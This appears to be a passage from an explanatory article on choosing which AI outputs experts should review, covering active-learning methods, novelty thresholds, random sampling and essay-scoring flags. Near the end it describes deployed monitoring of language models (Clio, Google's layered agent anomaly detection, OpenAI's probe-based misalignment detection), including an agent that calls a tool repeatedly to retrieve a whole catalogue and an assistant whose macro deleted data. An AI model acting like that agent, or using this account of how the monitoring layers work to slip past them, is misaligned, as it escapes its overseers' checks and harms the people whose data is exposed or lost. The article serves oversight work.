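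Their experiments with images support this. When each round added one to ten labels per class, TypiClust beat all the other methods by a wide margin, and those methods, including farthest-first selection, did no better than random. In the most extreme test, a classifier that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten labels chosen by TypiClust, 39.4 percentage points more than with ten random labels.

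Clustering and choosing typical items both contributed to the method's accuracy. Accuracy fell when the researchers took a random item or the least typical item from each cluster, and when they took typical items without clustering. Choosing the most uncertain images worked badly with few labels even when the researchers estimated uncertainty with a network trained on every label in the dataset, so unreliable estimates did not explain the failure of uncertainty-based selection.

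Unusual items become more useful when many items are labeled, but rarity alone is still not the best way to choose them. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) tested a reversed version of TypiClust that selects the least typical items, which is close to selecting by novelty. With a large labeling budget, it beat random selection but was not competitive with the best methods for that budget.

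In *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) divide active learning into three phases instead of two. They start from a bound on a model's error that has four terms: the model's error on the labelled data, the mismatch between the labelled data and the pool, the model's complexity, and a term that shrinks as labels accumulate. They track a measurable stand-in for each term and look for the points where a different term becomes dominant.

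On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the mismatch mattered most up to about 5,000 labels, and TypiClust led by about 2 percentage points in accuracy. Coverage and complexity mattered most from about 5,000 to 25,000 labels, which favoured coverage methods. Uncertainty-based methods did best after that. With embeddings from a model that had already learned from unlabelled images, these shifts came at lower label counts.

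The theory only partly explains the pattern. Its theorem proves that the dominant term changes in some labelling sequences, but the order of the phases comes from experiments, all of which used images. The researchers also standardise the stand-ins before comparing them, so the "dominant" term is the one furthest above its own average over the run, which may not be the one contributing most to the error.

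A team that collects 200 labels a week would need 25 weeks to reach 5,000. If the CIFAR-100 result applied equally to reward models, the team should label typical outputs for all of that time. But a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text, so this period could be much shorter.

When the phase is unknown, one option is to combine methods. In *Cleaning the Pool*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2025) have several selection methods each pick batches from random parts of the pool. They keep every item that at least one method picked, and repeat this for five rounds. They then choose the final batch from the remaining items by generalised coverage with an added weight for uncertainty. This beat the individual methods on six image datasets. They also tried the rule from *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* for switching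 methods as the budget grows, and found its performance inconsistent. A review team could use a simpler version by shortlisting the 2,000 most novel outputs and then choosing 200 that cover the shortlist.

### Outliers that a model cannot learn

Selecting for coverage keeps near-duplicates out of a batch, but not large groups of items that a model cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods on models that answer questions about photographs. Across five models and four datasets, the methods gave little or no improvement over random selection, and some did worse.

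To find out why, they trained a model on a whole dataset and recorded its confidence in the right answer to each question during training. For 25 to 30 per cent of the questions, the confidence stayed low throughout. In a random sample of 100 of these, all the questions belonged to recognisable groups, such as those that required reading text in the photograph or knowing what a symbol meant, and none were isolated mistakes in the data. The researchers call these groups collective outliers because each question looks ordinary by itself but the group differs from the rest.

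The selection methods chose these questions much more often than random selection, which took them only in proportion to their number. Uncertainty-based methods chose them because the model had low confidence in its answers. Farthest-first selection chose them because they differed from the labelled examples. The model then failed to learn a useful representation of them, so they continued to look different and the method kept choosing them.

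When the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn, the selection methods needed only a third to half as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less. A team could not copy this, because identifying the hardest examples required labels for the whole pool. It could instead check after each round whether the reward model has improved on the kinds of output it was recently trained on, and stop collecting labels for any kind where it has not.

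Outputs that a reward model cannot learn to judge may still be worth expert review. For example, more labels would not help a reward model identify the reports that use the old definition of an "active customer", because its only input is the reports' text. An expert who knows the new definition can identify them.

### Prompt diversity and uncertainty in preference data

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested batch selection on human preferences between summaries. Their pool had about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts but only about 14,000 different posts, so each post appeared in six or seven comparisons on average.

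Their method, BAL-PM, combines the reward model's uncertainty with the diversity of the prompts. For the first part, they trained several small networks on top of a fixed language model and measured

$$U = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to the first summary being preferred, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $K$ networks, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. If two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $U$ is 0.37. If both give 0.5, $U$ is 0. The measure therefore favours comparisons where the networks disagree over those where all of them expect a toss-up. This matters because human judges agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of such comparisons, and more labels cannot remove that disagreement.

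This score alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit data. The method labelled comparisons in batches of 320 and updated the networks only after each batch. If one comparison had a high score, others involving the same post often did too, and adding the first to the batch did not lower their scores. Only about 70 per cent of the posts in a batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times.

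The second part of BAL-PM corrects this by estimating how much each prompt would add to the spread, or entropy, of the labelled prompts in embedding space. With the researchers' settings, it amounts to

$$e(x) = \log D(x) - \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n(x)}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all prompts, and $n(x)$ is the number of labelled prompts within that neighbourhood. If $n(x)$ is zero, the sum is zero. Doubling $D(x)$ adds 0.69 to the score. The first labelled prompt nearby subtracts 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.33. BAL-PM picks the comparison with the highest $U + \beta e(x)$, where $\beta$ is a weight, then updates $n(x)$ before the next pick. It doesn't recompute the uncertainty until the batch is complete, so each update takes little computation.

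BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to predict new Reddit comparisons equally well. On comparisons of news summaries, which were not in the training pool, it needed 68 per cent fewer. With 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the entire Reddit pool. The reduction in labels on Reddit was about the same with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters.

The researchers also found that selecting only for the spread of prompts, or only for uncertainty, did worse than the full method. So did selecting comparisons by high or low perplexity under the base language model. Adding the spread term to two other uncertainty scores improved both. For preference data, prompt diversity therefore seems to work best as a correction to an uncertainty score rather than a replacement for one.

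Unlike TypiClust, the spread term favours unusual prompts, because $\log D(x)$ is higher in sparse regions. On the line, it would take the two single outputs first. Its success from the early rounds onwards does not fit a simple rule that typical items come first. This may be because the base model already represented the prompts well, or because uncertainty also influenced every pick. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the term could favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered around the embedding space.

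A team with a small review budget may see smaller savings than these. The pool contained many comparisons for each post, so avoiding repeated posts had an unusually large benefit, and a queue with one output per prompt has less to gain. The researchers also used 33,083 further labelled comparisons, more than the 24,000 the method selected, to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. Values of $\beta$ ten times too high or too low still worked well, but a team would need some labelled comparisons outside the training set to check its own settings.

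## Running a review queue that uses novelty

A weekly queue for the customer-service assistant could follow five steps:

1. Choose a reference set and score every new output against it.
2. Flag the outputs that score above a threshold.
3. Group near-duplicates among the flagged outputs, and send one from each group to an expert.
4. Record the verdict.
5. Update the reference set.

The reference set here is the outputs that experts have already read. A new team has none, so it could spend its first three weeks reading random samples. At 200 outputs a week, that gives 600 verdicts and a first estimate of the error rate. The team should keep about a third of these outputs out of the reference set and use them to set the threshold. An output in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, so a threshold based on those distances would flag almost everything new.

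### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is an empirical quantile. The team sorts the scores of the held-out familiar outputs and flags any new output that scores above a chosen percentile, such as the 95th. A conformal p-value, which Li, Magesh and Veeravalli applied to prompts, sets a similar threshold with an exact guarantee. If 4 of 199 held-out outputs score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is (4 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.025. A team that flags every output with a $p$ of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5 per cent of familiar outputs on average, whatever the distribution of scores. The guarantee requires new familiar outputs to come from the same mix as the held-out ones. The average is taken over possible held-out sets, so the actual rate depends on the set the team uses. It will usually be between 2.4 and 8.4 per cent with 199 held-out outputs, and between 4 and 6 per cent with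 1,999.

Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most flagged outputs can be false alarms. In the earlier example, the imperfect detector flagged only 5 per cent of the 9,500 familiar outputs, but those 475 made up more than half of the 875 it flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged outputs to a level $\alpha$ that the team chooses. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest of the $N$ p-values is at most $i\alpha/N$, and flags the $i$ outputs with the smallest p-values.

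With 199 held-out outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, and about 47 of the 9,500 familiar outputs will have it. If 300 novel outputs also have it, the total is 347. At an $\alpha$ of 20 per cent, the limit for the 347th output is 0.0069, which is above 0.005, so the team flags all 347, and about 14 per cent are false alarms. If only 100 novel outputs had that p-value, the limit for the 147th would be 0.0029, and the team would flag none of them. With so few held-out outputs, the procedure flags either at least 250 outputs or none.

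Neither method limits harmless novelties, because a false alarm here means a familiar output that the team flags.

If a team reads the 200 highest-scoring outputs instead of setting a threshold, its queue will be full even in a week when the assistant does nothing new. With a threshold, the queue would be short that week, and the team would know it could better spend the time on random review.

### Grouping outputs and recording verdicts

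There may still be more flagged outputs than reviewers can read, and many may be near-copies of one another. The team can link any two outputs whose embeddings are within a chosen distance of each other and treat each linked set as one group, or it can use one of the batch methods described earlier.

Reading one output from a group is enough only if every output in the group deserves the same verdict. If 20 per cent of 150 similar database queries are wrong, a reviewer who reads one at random will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time. Reading five reduces that to 33 per cent, and reading ten reduces it to 11 per cent. It therefore makes sense to read more outputs from large groups and from groups where an error would do serious damage.

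For each reviewed output, the team should store the text, the embedding, the novelty score, the policy and embedder versions, the group size, the verdict and the reason for it. It should also store the probability with which it selected the output, which it will need to estimate the overall error rate.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Updating the reference set is the hardest step to get right. Once a reviewed output is added, similar outputs get low novelty scores, which is what the team wants if the verdict was correct. But if the expert missed an error, the queue will skip later outputs that repeat it.

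Suppose experts miss 20 per cent of the errors they read, and the assistant starts writing 50 queries a week that all contain the same mistake. The queue sends one of them to an expert. If the expert misses the mistake, only random review can find it. With 100 random readings a week, that takes two and a half weeks on average, or 125 weeks if the assistant makes the mistake only once a week. Rare failures without precedent were the best argument for novelty review, but under this procedure they may be read only once.

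Experts can disagree often when judging text. Texas scores written answers in its school tests by computer and sends more than a quarter of them to people. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that two human raters, scoring the ideas in an essay from 0 to 3, agreed on 60 to 69 per cent of a random sample, depending on the question. Reviewers would probably agree more often on whether a database query works, but a single reading is still weak grounds for treating a whole kind of output as safe.

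The table compares ways of updating the reference set.

| What the team does | Repeats of a known error | Repeats of a missed error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds every reviewed output | Look familiar | Look familiar | Both kinds of error drop out of the queue |
| Adds only outputs judged sound | Return to the queue | Look familiar | Experts keep rereading known errors |
| Adds every output with its verdict | Go to a separate check | Look familiar until someone overturns the verdict | Storing and searching the verdicts |
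| Treats a kind as familiar only after three readings | Look familiar after three readings | Get three chances of detection | Three times as many readings for each new kind |
| Removes outputs after six months | Return after six months | Return after six months | Experts reread sound outputs |

Keeping the expert's verdict on each reviewed output is more useful than adding only the outputs judged sound to the reference set, which would still include any errors the expert missed. With the verdicts, a new output close to a known error can go straight to an automatic check or a correction, and one whose neighbours have mixed verdicts can go to an expert. If a random check later overturns an approval, the team can also find the outputs that skipped review because they resembled the approved one.

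Requiring three readings works well when experts make independent mistakes. If each expert misses 20 per cent of errors, only 0.8 per cent get past all three. Extra readings don't help when the experts all lack the same information, as with the reports that used the old definition of an "active customer". It is reasonable to keep every verdict, ask for more readings where an error would have serious consequences, and have a second expert reread a random share of approved outputs without seeing the first verdict. In Texas, a second person read all the essays that went to human raters and a quarter of the shorter answers.

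### Why part of the budget should be random

Random review finds familiar errors, gives reviewers another chance to catch missed errors, and supplies new held-out outputs for the threshold. It also lets the team estimate how many of the week's outputs are wrong. A novelty queue alone cannot provide this estimate, because if the team reads only the 200 highest-scoring outputs, the others cannot be selected and the sample contains no information about them.

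If every output has a known, non-zero chance of selection, the estimate is simple. Each error counts as one divided by the probability $\pi_i$ with which the team selected that output:

$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_{\text{wrong outputs reviewed}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

In the table, the team reads 100 random outputs from the 875 it has flagged and 100 from the other 9,125.

| | Outputs | Read | Wrong | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
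|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 875 | 100 | 20 | 8.75 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 9,125 | 100 | 2 | 91.25 | 182.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 22 | | 357.5 |

The experts found errors in 11 per cent of the outputs they read, but the estimated error rate for the week is 3.6 per cent. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 6 per cent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the outputs that were not flagged, where finding one more error would have raised the estimated number of errors by 91.

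A purely random sample of 200 would have estimated the error rate about as precisely, but it would have found only about 7 errors. Using half the reviews for flagged outputs triples that number in this example. The gain depends on how well novelty predicts error. With the weaker detector from the earlier example, where 4.3 per cent of flagged outputs and 2.9 per cent of the rest are wrong, the mixed sample finds about 7 errors compared with 6 for a random sample, and its standard error is 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.2.

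Grouping affects the calculation. If the team reads one random output from a group of 150, that output has a selection probability of 1/150, and an error in it counts as 150 errors. If the team always reads the most typical member, the formula no longer works, because the other 149 have no chance of selection. Errors that experts miss also lower the estimate. If they miss 20 per cent, the true figure in the example is nearer 447 than 357.5. The team can use the second readings to work out the size of this correction.

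The team can also use the random half to check whether the queue works. If flagged outputs are wrong no more often than the others over several months, the detector no longer beats random review, and the team should spend its time differently.

### When the policy, prompts or embedder changes

Replacing the embedder invalidates every stored distance, because vectors from two models are not comparable. The team has to embed the stored texts again and set a new threshold. If the embeddings come from the policy's internal vectors, replacing the policy has the same effect.

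A new policy may also write differently enough to raise most scores at once. If 40 per cent of outputs suddenly have p-values below 0.05, the held-out outputs no longer represent ordinary ones. The better response is to read a larger random sample for a few weeks and use it to rebuild both the reference set and the held-out set. Raising the threshold until the queue is manageable again would hide the change. Old verdicts also become less reliable, because the new policy may write incorrect refund letters that look just like the old policy's correct ones.

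The Texas results show how a threshold can drift. The state first scored answers with a model trained on earlier tests, then with one retrained on that spring's answers. Each was supposed to send the 10 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence to people. On one essay question, the two together sent 24.3 per cent. The total should have been at most 20 per cent, even if the two models flagged entirely different answers, so at least one was flagging more than intended. These were confidence scores, but a novelty threshold based on old outputs can fail in the same way.

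Changes in prompts are easier to detect when customers ask for something new, because the replies will often look new too. A change in the facts is more dangerous. If the company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, a letter that was correct last week becomes wrong, but its novelty score stays the same because the text hasn't changed. The team should then withdraw its verdicts on refund letters and review a new sample.

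### Flags in automated essay scoring

Testing organisations have long used flags like these to decide which essays people should score. These people are checking the program's score, so an error means a wrong score rather than a bad essay.

The Texas evaluation covers 9.7 million answers to 24 reading and writing questions. People scored a random sample of about 10 per cent, along with answers that triggered certain flags or that the program scored with low confidence. The flag closest to a novelty score measures how much of an answer is made up of words missing from the program's training sample. It picked out about 65,000 answers, and expert raters gave zeros to 97–100 per cent of them, depending on the question.

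The flag was very good at recognising bad answers. The Texas Education Agency found that it agreed with human scores so closely that people might not need to read these answers at all. If the program can safely give them zero by itself, human review changes almost nothing. A review team could likewise find that reading garbled outputs adds little, because a simple automatic filter would catch them.

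The confidence flag was more useful. On short answers, the program and the human raters disagreed about 13 per cent of the time in the random sample and 27.5 per cent among the low-confidence answers. Part of the increase arose because the low-confidence answers were harder to judge, as human raters also agreed with each other 6 percentage points less often on them. A novelty queue needs this kind of comparison, which was possible only because Texas also had a random sample. The state used only the random sample to retrain the program, which kept the flagged answers from distorting the training data.

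Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, studied the flags in e-rater, Educational Testing Service's essay-scoring program. Some flags were more consistent than others at identifying essays that the program was likely to score differently from people. On three of the four writing tasks, the program had relatively little difficulty with scoring, which leaves fewer such essays to flag. A team should therefore measure each flag's yield separately on each kind of task.

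The outputs used to test a flag also have to be realistic. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman discusses a program that writes incoherent essays designed to get high marks from scoring software. ETS researchers built a flag that recognises these essays. Perelman objects that the flag solves a nonexistent problem, because no student could use the program during a test. A novelty detector that does well on scrambled text may likewise be catching outputs that the policy never produces.

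### Deployed systems for language models

Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with its Claude models by subject. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system embeds the summaries, clusters them and gives each cluster a title (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio assigned 94 per cent of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known subjects to the right category.

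For safety work, authorised staff look through the clusters and investigate suspicious ones. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Reviewers who read only one output per group could miss this kind of abuse, because the evidence was the number of similar requests, not the content of any one request. Group size and the number of accounts involved are therefore worth showing to reviewers.

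Tamkin and colleagues also had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the average rating in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The correlation was 0.71. Clusters where the two measures differed revealed mistakes in the classifiers, which often passed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The researchers describe such cases but do not report the yield, meaning the share of investigated clusters that contained abuse. They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, a task where a novelty score might help.

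Google's system is closer to a novelty queue. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, lightweight statistical and machine-learning detectors first flag unusual sessions in AI agents' logs. A second layer analyses those sessions and produces a written explanation of its verdict, and a third examines individual uses of tools. The overview lists the threats the system looks for but gives no figures for accuracy or yield.

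*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that was in private preview in September 2026. In its example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session is unusual, but it has no errors and breaks no explicit rule, and statistics alone cannot determine whether it is a harmless novelty or the start of a data theft. Having a language model review the flagged sessions saves experts' time, but it does not review any session that the first layer classifies as ordinary.

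OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence for the company's internal traffic. Probes first read a model's internal activations, then a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Like random review, these audits matter because tests on past incidents cannot show how many new ones the first layer misses.

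In an earlier OpenAI project, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then to judge whether the assistant had done something wrong. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. That is about the same ratio as between novel and familiar outputs in the earlier example, but the source doesn't give the underlying rates, so reviewers could find many violations or few.

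Users' reactions can reveal errors that look ordinary. In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted whole rows. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's reply. A novelty score would probably have missed it too, since macros that delete rows are common. But by the time the user replied, the macro had already deleted the data.
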